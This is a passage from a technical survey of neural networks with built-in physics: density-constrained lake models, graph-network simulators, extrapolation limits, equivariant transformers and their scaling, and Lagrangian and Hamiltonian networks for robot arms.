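The density layer removed nearly all inversions in both lakes, while the soft constraint made almost no difference. Daw and colleagues explain that switching off units changes the network slightly, which is enough to undo a property that was learned rather than built in. The density layer did not reduce the error of the averaged predictions on Mendota, but it reduced it by 17% on Falling Creek, where data were scarcer. Its error on Falling Creek also rose most slowly as the training set shrank.

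A simpler method could also have removed the inversions. If an ordinary network's temperatures imply densities of 998.2, 999.1, 998.7 and 999.7 from top to bottom, sorting them gives a physically possible profile. Because the true densities are already in order, sorting can never increase the squared error in density. Neither baseline included this step, so some of the advantage shown in the table doesn't require the special architecture.

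Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, raises a similar objection in credit scoring, where a larger exposure should never lower the estimated risk. Lenders can already satisfy this rule with hand-made summaries of a borrower's history, such as moving averages, so comparing a constrained network only with unconstrained ones makes this guarantee look new. Tan built a recurrent network on the same principle as the lake model and compared its AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on synthetic data with that of other models that obey the rule. The network scored up to 0.019 higher than models whose averages suited the data badly, but stayed within 0.004 of the strongest hand-made alternative.

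A large model may also learn the density rule from data. Neog, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) pretrained *LakeFM*, a transformer, on more than 1.5 million samples from over 1,000 simulated lakes and 21 real ones. The team, which includes three of the lake network's developers, reports that the model's forecasts tend to obey the physics of lakes even though its architecture has no density layer. The simulations were physics-based, so this knowledge came from the training data. Nothing guarantees that the model will obey the density rule in an unusual lake.

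### Constraint, labels or less freedom

A layer of named quantities could improve accuracy because the constraint rules out impossible answers, because the labels for the hidden quantities give the network more to learn from, or because forcing information through a few numbers makes it harder to memorise the training examples, whatever those numbers mean. This last effect needs its own control, since random wiring performed as well as biological wiring in pathway networks.

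PhyNet's baselines only partly test how much its extra labels help. An ordinary network that also learned to predict pressure or velocity did slightly better than one that predicted only drag in the first study and slightly worse in the second, so one extra set of labels is not enough to explain PhyNet's lead. But no baseline received all of PhyNet's labels, and the comparison doesn't include a version of PhyNet with the same layers trained without the extra labels.

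The extended study also removed the loss term for average pressure and velocity, and PhyNet's score fell from 0.891 to 0.856, below the ordinary network's 0.874. A score of 1 means all relative errors are zero. On these figures, the named layers and the labels for individual particles lowered the score when used without the extra term. But the runs were noisy, so the result could be partly chance. The version without the term dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when the share of data used for training rose from 65 to 75%.

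The lake experiment separates the causes even less. Neither baseline had a density layer or density labels, so comparing them with the full model tests the layer, the labels and the constraint together. Daw and colleagues computed the labels from the temperatures, so the labels contain no new measurements, but they teach the network the density formula. Two more runs would have helped separate these effects, one with density labels but increments that may be negative, and one with the constraint but no density labels. A third run could measure the effect of reduced freedom by forcing the hidden variable to increase along a shuffled order of depths.

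*Physics2Weight* (2026) tests constraints separately, using a language model to write a network's architecture and weights directly from a physical law. Adding physical constraints cut the median number of violations from 3 to 1 on one equation and from 2 to 0 on another, but it didn't reduce the error on any of the four equations tested. Giving the network the form of the analytical solution, where one was available, reduced the error substantially. The Lake Mendota results show the same pattern, with far fewer violations but no gain in the accuracy of the averaged prediction. A rule such as "density never decreases" excludes many bad answers but is little help in finding the right one among those that remain.

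Labels in the middle of a network may also help by giving earlier layers a more direct training signal, regardless of which functions the network can represent. During training, a correction from the output passes backwards through every later layer before it reaches an earlier one, and each layer can shrink it. If five layers each halve the correction, only 1/32 of it arrives. *Learning to Think in Physics* (2026) analyses this effect in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and shows that applying a physics loss directly to a hidden layer shortens the path. The same argument applies to PhyNet's pressure and velocity labels.

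### How a hidden variable loses its meaning

A hidden unit labelled "pressure" can have physically wrong values even when the network's output is accurate. Suppose the pressure part of a drag force is 6 and the shear part is 4. A network trained only on the total of 10 could fit it equally well with 9 and 1. If the next layer is trainable, even the scale of a hidden variable is arbitrary, because doubling the variable and halving the weight applied to it leaves the output unchanged. The machining model could have this problem, because its loss measures only the error in the diameters.

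A hard constraint does not prevent drift either. Without density labels, the lake network's Z could be any quantity that never decreases with depth, including depth itself. The final layers could then predict temperature from their other inputs alone, which include the temperature from the physics-based lake model. The predicted temperatures could therefore break the rule even though Z obeys it.

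PhyNet's results show that labels with little weight in the loss may not be enough to give hidden variables a physical meaning. In the simulations, the distributions of pressure in the 16 flow conditions fall into three distinct groups. Without the loss term for averages, PhyNet predicted nearly the same distribution for every condition, although its drag predictions remained usable. That version was still trained with a pressure label for every particle, but tuning had set the weights of the pressure and velocity labels between 0.00001 and 0.1, compared with 1 for the drag. With the term for averages, the predicted distributions fell into the three groups again. The predicted ratio of pressure drag to shear drag also rose as it did in the simulations, from 0.86 in the slowest, sparsest flow to 3.07 in the fastest, densest one. The simulated values were 0.81 and 3.60.

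Physical equations can keep a hidden variable physically meaningful when there are no labels for it. *PINP* (2025) describes a network that predicts how a flow will develop while inferring hidden quantities such as velocity and pressure. Removing the equations from training made the predictions less accurate, and the hidden quantities lost their physical meaning. Removing only the equation that links velocity to pressure also made the inferred velocity wrong.

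How well this works depends on how fully the equations and the data determine the hidden variables. Tan's network has two, a fading average of past exposures and the highest exposure so far, each computed from transformed inputs. Because the data were synthetic, Tan could compare what the network had learned with the true mechanism. The network recovered the rate at which old exposures fade and the transformation used for the maximum, but the data only partly determined the transformation used for the average.

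## Colliding objects: graph networks and rotation symmetry as data and compute grow

PhyNet takes the positions of exactly 15 neighbours. A network that predicts how objects move and collide can't rely on a fixed number, because one scene may contain three objects and the next three hundred. Learned simulators, networks trained to do what a physics engine does, therefore often build in the assumption that the same laws govern every object and every pair of objects. Some also build in rotation symmetry, and researchers have measured how much this symmetry helps as data and computation grow.

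### Message passing among three bodies

In a graph neural network that simulates motion, an edge runs from each object to every object it affects. The network updates the objects by message passing:

1. A shared function f computes the effect of one object (the sender) on another (the receiver) from the properties of both.
2. Each receiver adds up all the effects on it.
3. A second shared function g computes the receiver's new state from its old state and this sum.

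In a learned simulator, f and g are small trained networks. The table shows one round for three stars at rest on a line, with Newton's law of gravity replacing the networks. f returns the sender's mass divided by the squared distance, with a minus sign if the sender is on the left. g multiplies the sum by a time step of 0.1 and adds the result to the star's velocity.

| Star | Effects of the other two | Sum | New velocity |
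|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 0, mass 8) | 4/2² = 1 from B, 16/4² = 1 from C | 2 | 0.2 |
| B (position 2, mass 4) | −8/2² = −2 from A, 16/2² = 4 from C | 2 | 0.2 |
| C (position 4, mass 16) | −8/4² = −0.5 from A, −4/2² = −1 from B | −1.5 | −0.15 |

Adding a fourth star requires no new weights, because the computer applies the same f to six more ordered pairs and the same g to one more star. If the new star has a mass of 16 and is at position 8, A's sum rises by 16/8² = 0.25 to 2.25. An ordinary network whose input is a single list of three stars' masses, positions and velocities cannot accept a fourth. It would also have to learn the law of attraction separately for each of the six ordered pairs, whereas f learns from every pair in every scene.

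A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so relabelling the stars only relabels the outputs. This hard constraint, called permutation equivariance, lets the network run on any number of objects, but it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because f and g may receive values unlike any in the training data.

### From six stars to a million nodes

In *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016), Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind tested this design on stars under gravity, balls bouncing in a box, and strings of masses joined by springs. For each system, they trained the network on a million simulated examples to predict each object's velocity one millisecond ahead. The training scenes always contained six stars, six balls or 15 masses.

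On six stars, the interaction network had a squared error of 0.25, compared with 79 for an ordinary network that received all the inputs in one list and 82 for assuming that velocities stay constant. Sharing f and g may not explain the whole difference, because the interaction network also used relative positions, while the ordinary network had to learn that absolute position is irrelevant.

The next table shows what happened when the number of objects changed. The last column gives results for interaction networks trained on the same number of objects as they were tested on.

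| Test scene | Error if velocities stay constant | Trained on 6 stars, 6 balls or 15 masses | Trained on the test number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | 45 | 0.052 | 0.21 |
| 12 stars | 166 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0040 | 0.0019 |
| 5 masses | 0.0080 | 0.00052 | 0.0030 |
| 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00074 | 0.00066 |

For three stars and for five masses, training on the larger system gave better predictions than training on the smaller one. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that larger scenes give the network more examples of how objects interact. Testing a network trained on six stars on 12 raised the error 31-fold, but most of this increase comes from the harder task, since a network trained on 12 stars also had an error of 5.2. With nine balls, the transferred network had twice the error of one trained on nine.

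In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) represented water, sand and a sticky "goop" as thousands of particles and linked each particle only to those within a fixed radius. Ten rounds of message passing per time step let an effect travel across ten links. They trained one model on water falling onto ramps, with about 2,500 particles per scene, then ran it in a space with 32 times the area and for eight times as many steps, while more water flowed in. By the end, the scene contained 85,000 particles, 34 times as many as in training. In a similar run that reached 28,000 particles, the predicted flow looked much like the real simulator's.

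This kind of growth is probably easier to handle than adding stars, because the fixed radius gives a water particle about as many neighbours in a large tank as in a small one. Every star attracts every other, so each new star adds a term to every sum.

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also compared design choices for their simulator. Relative positions gave clearly lower errors than absolute ones, as expected when the physics is the same everywhere. One of the most important choices was how much random noise to add to the training inputs, which is independent of the architecture. A simulator uses its own predictions as its next inputs, so small errors accumulate. A little noise made long simulations more accurate, but too much made them worse. An earlier simulator had needed a special mechanism to keep a floating cube rigid, whereas theirs learned to preserve its shape from the data.

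Simulators usually describe solid objects with detailed surfaces as meshes of small triangles. A graph network has to link any parts of two surfaces that might touch, so the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. Rubanova, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision*, avoided this by training a small network for each object that returns the distance from any point to the object's surface. A surface node then needs only one link to each nearby object. For 300 shoes with 851,000 nodes in total, this reduces the worst case from about 700 billion links to about 250 million. They trained the simulator on benchmarks with three to ten objects per scene, yet it produced realistic motion in scenes with hundreds of objects and up to 1.1 million nodes.

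Claims about larger scenes need checking, because a model that can process more objects may still need further training to predict their motion. *EqCollide* (2025), for example, presents a simulator for soft objects that was trained on collisions between two objects. The simulator was then trained further on 200 three-object examples before its test of generalisation to three objects.

### Straight lines outside the training range

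In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation for when graph networks work outside their training range. They start with ordinary networks whose hidden units turn each weighted sum z into max(0, z), a function called ReLU. This function is zero when z is negative and rises in a straight line when z is positive, so the network's output consists of linear pieces. Many short pieces can approximate a curve inside the training range, but outside it the data no longer determine where the output should bend.

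Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the curve has a slope of 2. If the network continues in a straight line at that slope, it predicts 1 + 2·4 = 9 at x = 5, where the right answer is 25.

Xu and colleagues proved that this happens for a network with two layers in the idealised limit of infinite width and tiny training steps. If t is the distance from the origin in a direction v, the theorem states that

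f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) → β·h as t grows

where β is a constant slope for that direction. The slope comes within ε of β at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary finite networks, the change was faster. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to predictions just outside the training range, for more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. In over 96% of cases, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation.

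So ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions but not most others. Even for linear functions, they need training data in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues allowed only positive values for some inputs during training, the networks often failed on negative ones.

Other hidden units have different limits. Networks built from the S-shaped function tanh extrapolated tanh itself well if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other functions well. Two layers of squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions, but four layers didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The choice of hidden unit is an inductive bias that matters most where there are no training data.

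### Shortest paths and orbiting stars

Xu and colleagues' hypothesis is that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or inputs already contain the non-linear steps of the task, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear ones. They tested this on finding the length of the shortest path between two nodes of a graph. A standard algorithm repeats the update

d(u) ← min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

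where d(v) is the shortest distance found so far from the start to v, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. If two neighbours are at distances 3 and 5, and their edges to u have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is min(7, 6) = 6.

A graph network can copy this algorithm if step 2 of message passing takes the minimum instead of the sum. The trained function then has to learn only the addition d(v) + w(v, u), which is linear. With a sum in step 2, the trained functions would also have to approximate the minimum. Xu and colleagues trained both versions on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. Only the version with the minimum extrapolated well, though the choice mattered less for graphs like those in training. Even that version had high errors after training on graphs with very few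 or very many edges.

The second experiment concerned three stars orbiting under gravity. The training data contained no two stars closer than 30 metres. One test set used distances of 1 to 20 metres, and another doubled the masses. A graph network that received masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly on both tests. It did better when Xu and colleagues also attached the following quantity to each edge, where m is the sender's mass and x and y are the positions of the receiver and the sender:

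m·(y − x) / |y − x|³

This quantity gives the network no new information, but it performs the non-linear step in advance. It is Newton's law of gravity without the constant, so the trained functions only have to multiply by a constant and add. A designer must therefore already know almost the whole answer to supply this input.

Sharing one function between all pairs therefore helps a network handle more objects than it was trained on, but not objects with masses or distances outside the training range. In Battaglia and colleagues' tests, the 12 stars had masses and starting distances from the same ranges as the six in training. The summed effects on each star were larger than in training, but velocity depends linearly on that sum, and a ReLU network can extrapolate a linear relation. That may be why the error was at most 1.5 times that of a network trained on 12 stars.

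### An ordinary and an equivariant transformer

Message passing ensures that reordering the objects doesn't change a simulator's predictions, but it doesn't ensure that rotating the scene rotates the predictions to match. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, by Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues at Qualcomm (2025), tested whether building in rotation symmetry still helps when data and computation are plentiful. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide for two seconds. A network had to predict the objects' positions at the next moment from their positions at two earlier ones. The loss was the mean squared error in the positions of the corners of the triangles that make up the objects' surfaces.

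They compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. In both, each triangle receives a weighted sum of information from other triangles, which is in effect message passing with weights the transformer computes itself. The equivariant transformer stores part of its information in groups of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions, planes and rotations, and that change in a fixed way when the scene is rotated.

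The two networks shared other built-in structure. Both were permutation equivariant and reserved half of their attention heads, the units that compute these weights, for triangles of the same object. Both also averaged their predictions over each object and moved it as a rigid whole, which substantially improved accuracy in early trials. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding rotation, reflection and shift symmetry to an already structured model.

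### Half the loss at every budget

Brehmer and colleagues gave both transformers training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At each budget they tried several ways of dividing the operations between a larger network and longer training. They then fitted curves for the lowest loss achievable with C operations:

- ordinary transformer: 1.03·C^(−0.268)
- equivariant transformer: 0.14·C^(−0.236)

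The equivariant transformer's loss was lower by a factor of about two at every budget, which corresponds to a position error about 30% smaller because the loss is a squared error. On the fitted curves, the factor falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. But the 95% intervals for the curves' exponents overlap (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the data don't show whether the advantage shrinks, grows or stays the same as the budget increases. If the fitted trend continued, the curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

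On this task, building in symmetry lowered the power law's constant factor but did not detectably change its exponent. In contrast, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found higher exponents for equivariant models of atomic forces.

With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss. However, training times for the same number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten in these experiments. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently because it performs many small operations, so much of its advantage could disappear when training is measured in hours instead of operations. Brehmer and colleagues expect better code to narrow this gap.

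The two networks also differed in how best to use more computation. With ten times the computation, the best ordinary transformer, according to the fits, is twice as large and trained on five times as many examples. The best equivariant transformer is almost five times as large and trained on twice as many examples. A comparison that gave both networks the same size and training length could therefore favour either one. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant transformer can represent free flight with very few weights but needs many more to predict collisions accurately.

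The largest training run used about a millionth of the compute that developers used for the largest language models of the time. The study tested only two general-purpose networks on one task, and both were less accurate than simulators designed specifically for rigid objects.

### Rotated copies and repeated scenes

In a second set of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of data from roughly 370 single-step examples to 37 million, so networks with less data saw each example more often. The equivariant transformer's lead over the ordinary one grew substantially as the amount of data fell, as one would expect from the theorems on sample savings.

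Data augmentation removed this lead on a small data set. The ordinary transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one when it trained for thousands of passes through the data, with newly shifted and rotated copies each time. With the largest data set, which each network saw only once, computation was the limit rather than data. Augmentation made no difference there, and the equivariant transformer kept its advantage. This is the opposite of the common expectation that built-in symmetry matters only when data are scarce.

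On the artery data sets, by contrast, augmentation had not worked as well as built-in symmetry. One possible reason for the difference is that augmentation had fewer transformations to cover for the falling objects. The ordinary transformer doesn't receive the direction of gravity, so Brehmer and colleagues augmented the data with only horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical axis.

Good coverage of the transformations seems essential. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that, in tests on small networks, ordinary networks closed the gap in task error when the rotated copies covered every rotation, though they still didn't obey the symmetry exactly. When the copies covered only some rotations, neither gap closed, even with 313 times as many parameters and 16 times as much data.

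### A simulator without rotation symmetry

*RigidFormer* (2026), from MIT and Meta, presents a simulator that, like both of Brehmer and colleagues' transformers, is permutation equivariant and forces each object to move as a rigid body. It doesn't build in rotation symmetry. The transformer treats each object as a single unit, and the network predicts the acceleration of four points on each object. A standard formula then finds the rotation and shift that best match those predictions, and the simulator applies them to the whole object.

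On a benchmark like the one Brehmer and colleagues used, *RigidFormer* had an average position error of 0.108 metres after 100 frames, compared with 0.176 metres for HopNet, a graph-based simulator. *RigidFormer* also needed only 12 milliseconds per step, while HopNet needed about 4,200. HopNet has more physics built in. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes it as linking the nodes on objects' surfaces according to principles derived from Newton's laws. The two simulators differ in too many ways to show that those links reduce accuracy, but a model without them can evidently be more accurate.

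*RigidFormer* also ran on scenes with 64, 125 and 216 cubes. After 50 steps, its position error was 1.21 metres with 64 cubes and 0.13 metres with 216. The scenes also differed in other ways, so the lower error doesn't mean that adding objects makes prediction easier.

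## Robot arms and pendulums: networks built around the equations of motion

The learned simulators for colliding objects share functions between objects, and some build in rotational symmetry, but they still have to learn the laws of motion from data. For a robot arm, engineers know the form of the equation of motion from mechanics, but often don't know the numbers in it, such as how the mass is spread along each link. They can build a network around the equation, so that training only has to find the masses and energies in it.

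### Energies, torques and the mass matrix

Suppose a weight of mass m = 1 kg hangs from a light rod of length l = 1 m, at an angle q from the vertical. A dot means a rate of change, so q̇ is the angular velocity and q̈ the angular acceleration. The weight has kinetic energy T = ½·m·l²·q̇² because it moves, and potential energy V = m·g·l·(1 − cos q) because it has risen, where g = 9.8 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. Physicists call the difference ℒ = T − V the Lagrangian. The Euler–Lagrange equation turns it into an equation of motion:

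d/dt(∂ℒ/∂q̇) − ∂ℒ/∂q = τ

Here τ is the torque, or turning force, of a motor at the pivot. For the pendulum this gives m·l²·q̈ + m·g·l·sin q = τ. Holding the pendulum still at 30° takes 4.9 newton-metres (N·m), and accelerating it at 2 rad/s² from that angle takes 6.9 N·m.

For an arm with several joints, q is a list of angles and the kinetic energy is ½·q̇ᵀ·M(q)·q̇. The mass matrix M depends on the posture, since an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The equation becomes

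M(q)·q̈ + Ṁ(q)·q̇ − ½·∂/∂q(q̇ᵀ·M(q)·q̇) + G(q) = τ

- M(q)·q̈ is the inertial torque, which accelerates the joints.
- The two middle terms are the Coriolis and centrifugal torques, which arise because moving joints push on one another.
- G(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity.
- τ is the torque applied to the joints.

Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, made this equation the last stage of a neural network called DeLaN. The trainable part receives only the joint angles and outputs G(q) and a lower-triangular matrix L(q), which has zeros above its diagonal. DeLaN then computes M = L·Lᵀ, differentiates it and inserts the results into the equation. Training reduces the difference between the computed and measured torques, without labels for the separate terms.

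Computing M as LLᵀ ensures that a moving arm has positive kinetic energy. If a network for two joints returned M directly, it could return (1, 2; 2, 1), for which velocities of 1 and −1 give an energy of ½·(1 − 4 + 1) = −1. If it returns L = (1, 0; 2, 1) instead, then M = (1, 2; 2, 5) and the energy is ½·[(q̇₁ + 2q̇₂)² + q̇₂²], which is positive for any motion. This is true for every L with positive numbers on its diagonal, which DeLaN's output functions guarantee.

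In DeLaN, velocity and acceleration enter only through the equation of motion, so the Coriolis and centrifugal torques quadruple when every joint moves twice as fast, as they should. An ordinary network that takes q, q̇ and q̈ as inputs has to learn this quadratic relationship from the speeds in its training data, and the results of Xu and colleagues suggest that it will extrapolate linearly beyond those speeds.

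### Unseen letters and higher speeds

Lutter and colleagues tested whether the computed torques could control a robot. The model predicted the torque needed to follow a desired path, and a weak feedback controller corrected the remaining deviations. Every model started from random weights, learned while the robot moved, and had to compute each torque within 5 milliseconds.

A simulated two-joint arm had to draw 20 single-stroke letters. After training on eight of them, chosen at random, DeLaN drew all 20 about as accurately as a controller that used the simulator's own equations and parameters. An ordinary network of the same dimensions made clear errors on the letters it had not trained on. In a separate comparison of torque errors, DeLaN's advantage grew as the number of training letters fell.

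In the speed test, both networks learned from two smooth paths at normal speed and then had to follow the same paths faster. They did equally well at the training speed, but the ordinary network's error rose much more at higher speeds. DeLaN's error also rose, because its torque errors grow with the square of the speed.

The ordinary network is a weak baseline here. Classical system identification uses the arm's known geometry to fit its masses and related parameters by linear regression. In simulation, Lutter and colleagues found that this method extrapolated better than DeLaN to both new letters and higher speeds. DeLaN's advantage is that it doesn't require the geometry.

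The real robot was a Barrett WAM, a seven-joint arm, and the models learned the motion of four of those joints. The joints are driven by cables that stretch, so equations for rigid bodies describe the arm only approximately. At the training speed, the arm followed the path best with the ordinary network, and DeLaN did slightly better than an analytic model based on published parameters. At higher speeds, the ordinary network's error grew much faster than DeLaN's.

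A later test on the same arm gave the opposite result. In *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (Lutter and Peters, 2021), the ordinary network extrapolated better than DeLaN, and the analytic model and system identification extrapolated better than either. Lutter and Peters attribute this to the cables, but the arm had the same cables in 2019. The later models were trained beforehand on about 200 seconds of data rather than during the experiment. That doesn't obviously explain the reversal either, because DeLaN had also extrapolated better in a 2019 comparison of torque errors on this arm, where the models were trained beforehand. The evidence that DeLaN copes with unfamiliar speeds is therefore consistent in simulation, but the hardware results conflict.

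The 2021 version of DeLaN learns the potential energy V and differentiates it to get G, so it also supplies the total energy. Lutter and Peters used this energy to control a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging freely from its end. Their controller swings the pendulum upright by adding energy until the total matches that of the upright position. On the real device, this worked with DeLaN and with the analytic model but failed with system identification, which underestimated the masses. An ordinary network can't do this task because no sensor measures energy, so there are no labels to train it on.

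### Networks that learn one energy function

Two related designs learn a single function and differentiate it to get the motion, much as models of molecules get the forces on atoms from a learned energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, described a system by its positions q and momenta p. Their network turns these into one number, H, and the system moves according to Hamilton's equations:

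dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1, the energy is H = ½q² + ½p², so q changes at the rate p and p at the rate −q. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)·(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)·(∂H/∂q) = 0

The model therefore conserves H for every setting of its weights, but H is the network's estimate of the energy and can differ from the true energy.

The table compares this design with an ordinary network that predicts the rates of change directly. The test loss measures the error in those rates. The energy error is the squared difference between true and predicted energy in a longer simulation. Greydanus and colleagues multiplied the figures for the orbits by a million and all other figures by a thousand.

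| System | Test loss, ordinary / Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary / Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 / 36 | 170 / 0.38 |
| Ideal pendulum | 35 / 36 | 42 / 25 |
| Real pendulum | 2.2 / 6.0 | 390 / 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 30 / 2.8 | 63,000 / 39 |

On the spring and the ideal pendulum, the Hamiltonian and ordinary networks predicted rates of change equally well, but the ordinary network's errors added up to a gain or loss of energy over time. The real pendulum slowly lost energy to friction, which a Hamiltonian network can't represent, and the Hamiltonian network's test loss was almost three times the ordinary network's. A model can also keep energy steady and still predict the wrong positions. With three orbiting bodies, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was thousands of times smaller than the ordinary network's, but its test loss was no better (49 against 38,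 with uncertainties of about 40 or more on both).

Momentum is also an awkward input. Robots measure velocity, and for linked bodies the momentum of a joint is not simply a mass times its velocity. Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, avoided it by learning ℒ(q, q̇) with one network and solving the Euler–Lagrange equation for the acceleration:

q̈ = (∂²ℒ/∂q̇²)⁻¹·[∂ℒ/∂q − (∂²ℒ/∂q∂q̇)·q̇]

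"Lagrangian Neural Networks" describes a network trained on 600,000 states of a simulated double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another. Its final loss was almost the same as an ordinary network's, but over 100 time steps its energy was off by 0.4% of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. Unlike DeLaN, this design doesn't assume that kinetic energy depends on the square of velocity, so it can also describe a particle moving close to the speed of light.

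That freedom lets the matrix of second derivatives become nearly impossible to invert. Because the formula inverts this matrix, small errors then produce huge accelerations. DeLaN prevents this by keeping M away from zero. The next table shows how long each design could predict the motion of a simulated two-joint arm before it was off by about 5°, as measured by Lutter and Peters.

| Model | Trained on 100,000 states from the whole range | Trained on 2,500 states from drawn letters |
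|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, M and V learned separately (DeLaN) | 5.64 s | 2.32 s |
| Lagrangian, one function | 3.59 s | 2.76 s |
| Hamiltonian, M and V learned separately | 5.09 s | 2.90 s |
| Hamiltonian, one function | 3.80 s | 2.19 s |
| Ordinary network | 2.52 s | 1.81 s |

All four physical designs beat the ordinary network. Their best prediction lasted 2.2 times as long as the ordinary network's with the large data set, but only 1.6 times as long with the small one. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as size, because the letters cover only a small part of the arm's possible motion.

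A model that conserves energy can still make unstable predictions. Lutter and Peters point out that outside the training range the learned potential energy is essentially random and may have no lower limit, so the simulated system can keep accelerating while its total energy stays constant.

### What accounts for the gain

The usual explanation for these results was that the networks conserve energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* by separating the assumptions built into the networks. Their baseline was a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change of a system's state, which a numerical solver then adds up over time. They simulated frictionless chains of pendulums and chains of weights joined by springs, and had the networks predict motion over periods 20 times as long as those in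 training.

Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs that predicted the motion with the same error also violated conservation of the true energy by the same amount, and in both the violation grew steadily with time. A Hamiltonian network can violate it because training fits only the slopes of the learned energy function, H. A slope that is wrong by 0.01 over a distance of 100 puts H itself off by 1, so conserving the learned H need not conserve the true energy.

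Another candidate was the symplectic property, meaning that motion preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta. On the systems studied here, a model has this property exactly when some energy function generates its motion through Hamilton's equations. Gruver and colleagues trained the neural ODE with an added loss term that penalised violations of the property. Even at the best strength, the penalty barely improved long predictions, and on larger systems smaller violations sometimes came with larger errors. The penalty doesn't enforce the property exactly, but predictions didn't consistently improve even where the violations became very small.

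Building in a much simpler fact did help, namely that position changes at a rate equal to velocity. An ordinary neural ODE has to learn this from data. If it returns 2.01 for a velocity of 2, the predicted position drifts by 0.01 every second, even if the forces are right. Gruver and colleagues fixed this relation in the architecture and had the network predict only the acceleration. The resulting neural ODE matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. Hamiltonian networks also did much better when they learned kinetic and potential energy separately, which imposes the same relation.

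Hamiltonian networks kept their advantage on chains of pendulums. The state of a chain is described by angles, and the formula for its acceleration has many more terms than the formula for its energy, so the energy is easier to learn. For weights on springs, described in x and y coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the advantage disappeared or reversed.

This account also fits the simulated two-joint arm. Lutter and Peters' ordinary network already predicted only accelerations, so the link between position and velocity can't explain why DeLaN's predictions stayed accurate for twice as long. But the arm's state consisted of joint angles, for which an energy function is simpler to learn. Gruver and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover two other systems, a pendulum among magnets and a spinning rotor, on which the plain neural ODE did best.

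### The cost of leaving out friction

Real joints have friction. Suppose friction at the pendulum's pivot resists any motion with a torque of 0.5 N·m. Raising the weight slowly and steadily past 30° then takes 5.4 N·m, and lowering it takes 4.4 N·m. In DeLaN's equation, velocities appear only as squares and products, so reversing the motion doesn't change the predicted torque. Its best prediction is therefore 4.9 N·m in both directions.

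How much this matters depends on how the robot measures torque. A sensor on the joint side of the gears measures the torque that reaches the joint after friction losses, and DeLaN's equation applies to that torque. Many industrial robots have no such sensor, so engineers estimate the motor's torque from its electric current, and this estimate includes the torque needed to overcome friction.

*Newtonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Trinh, Geist and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs in this situation on a MABI MAX 100, a six-joint industrial robot that weighs about 1,250 kg. The table gives the errors for the first four joints on held-out data, with each joint's torque scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The hybrid model computes the rigid-body torques from the manufacturer's data, and a network adds the rest.

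| Model | Joint 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's data with a simple friction formula | 0.400 | 0.547 | 0.740 | 0.613 |
| One Lagrangian function | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| One Lagrangian function plus a free network | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.109 |
| DeLaN | 0.077 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Hybrid model | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary network | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.095 | 0.174 |
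| Ordinary network with memory | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.136 |

Adding a free network to the Lagrangian one cut the error by about two-thirds on the first three joints. This reduction is a rough measure of the error caused by the missing friction, though a free network can also correct other faults. On joint 5, every learned model had an error of about 0.43 or 0.44, so architecture made almost no difference.

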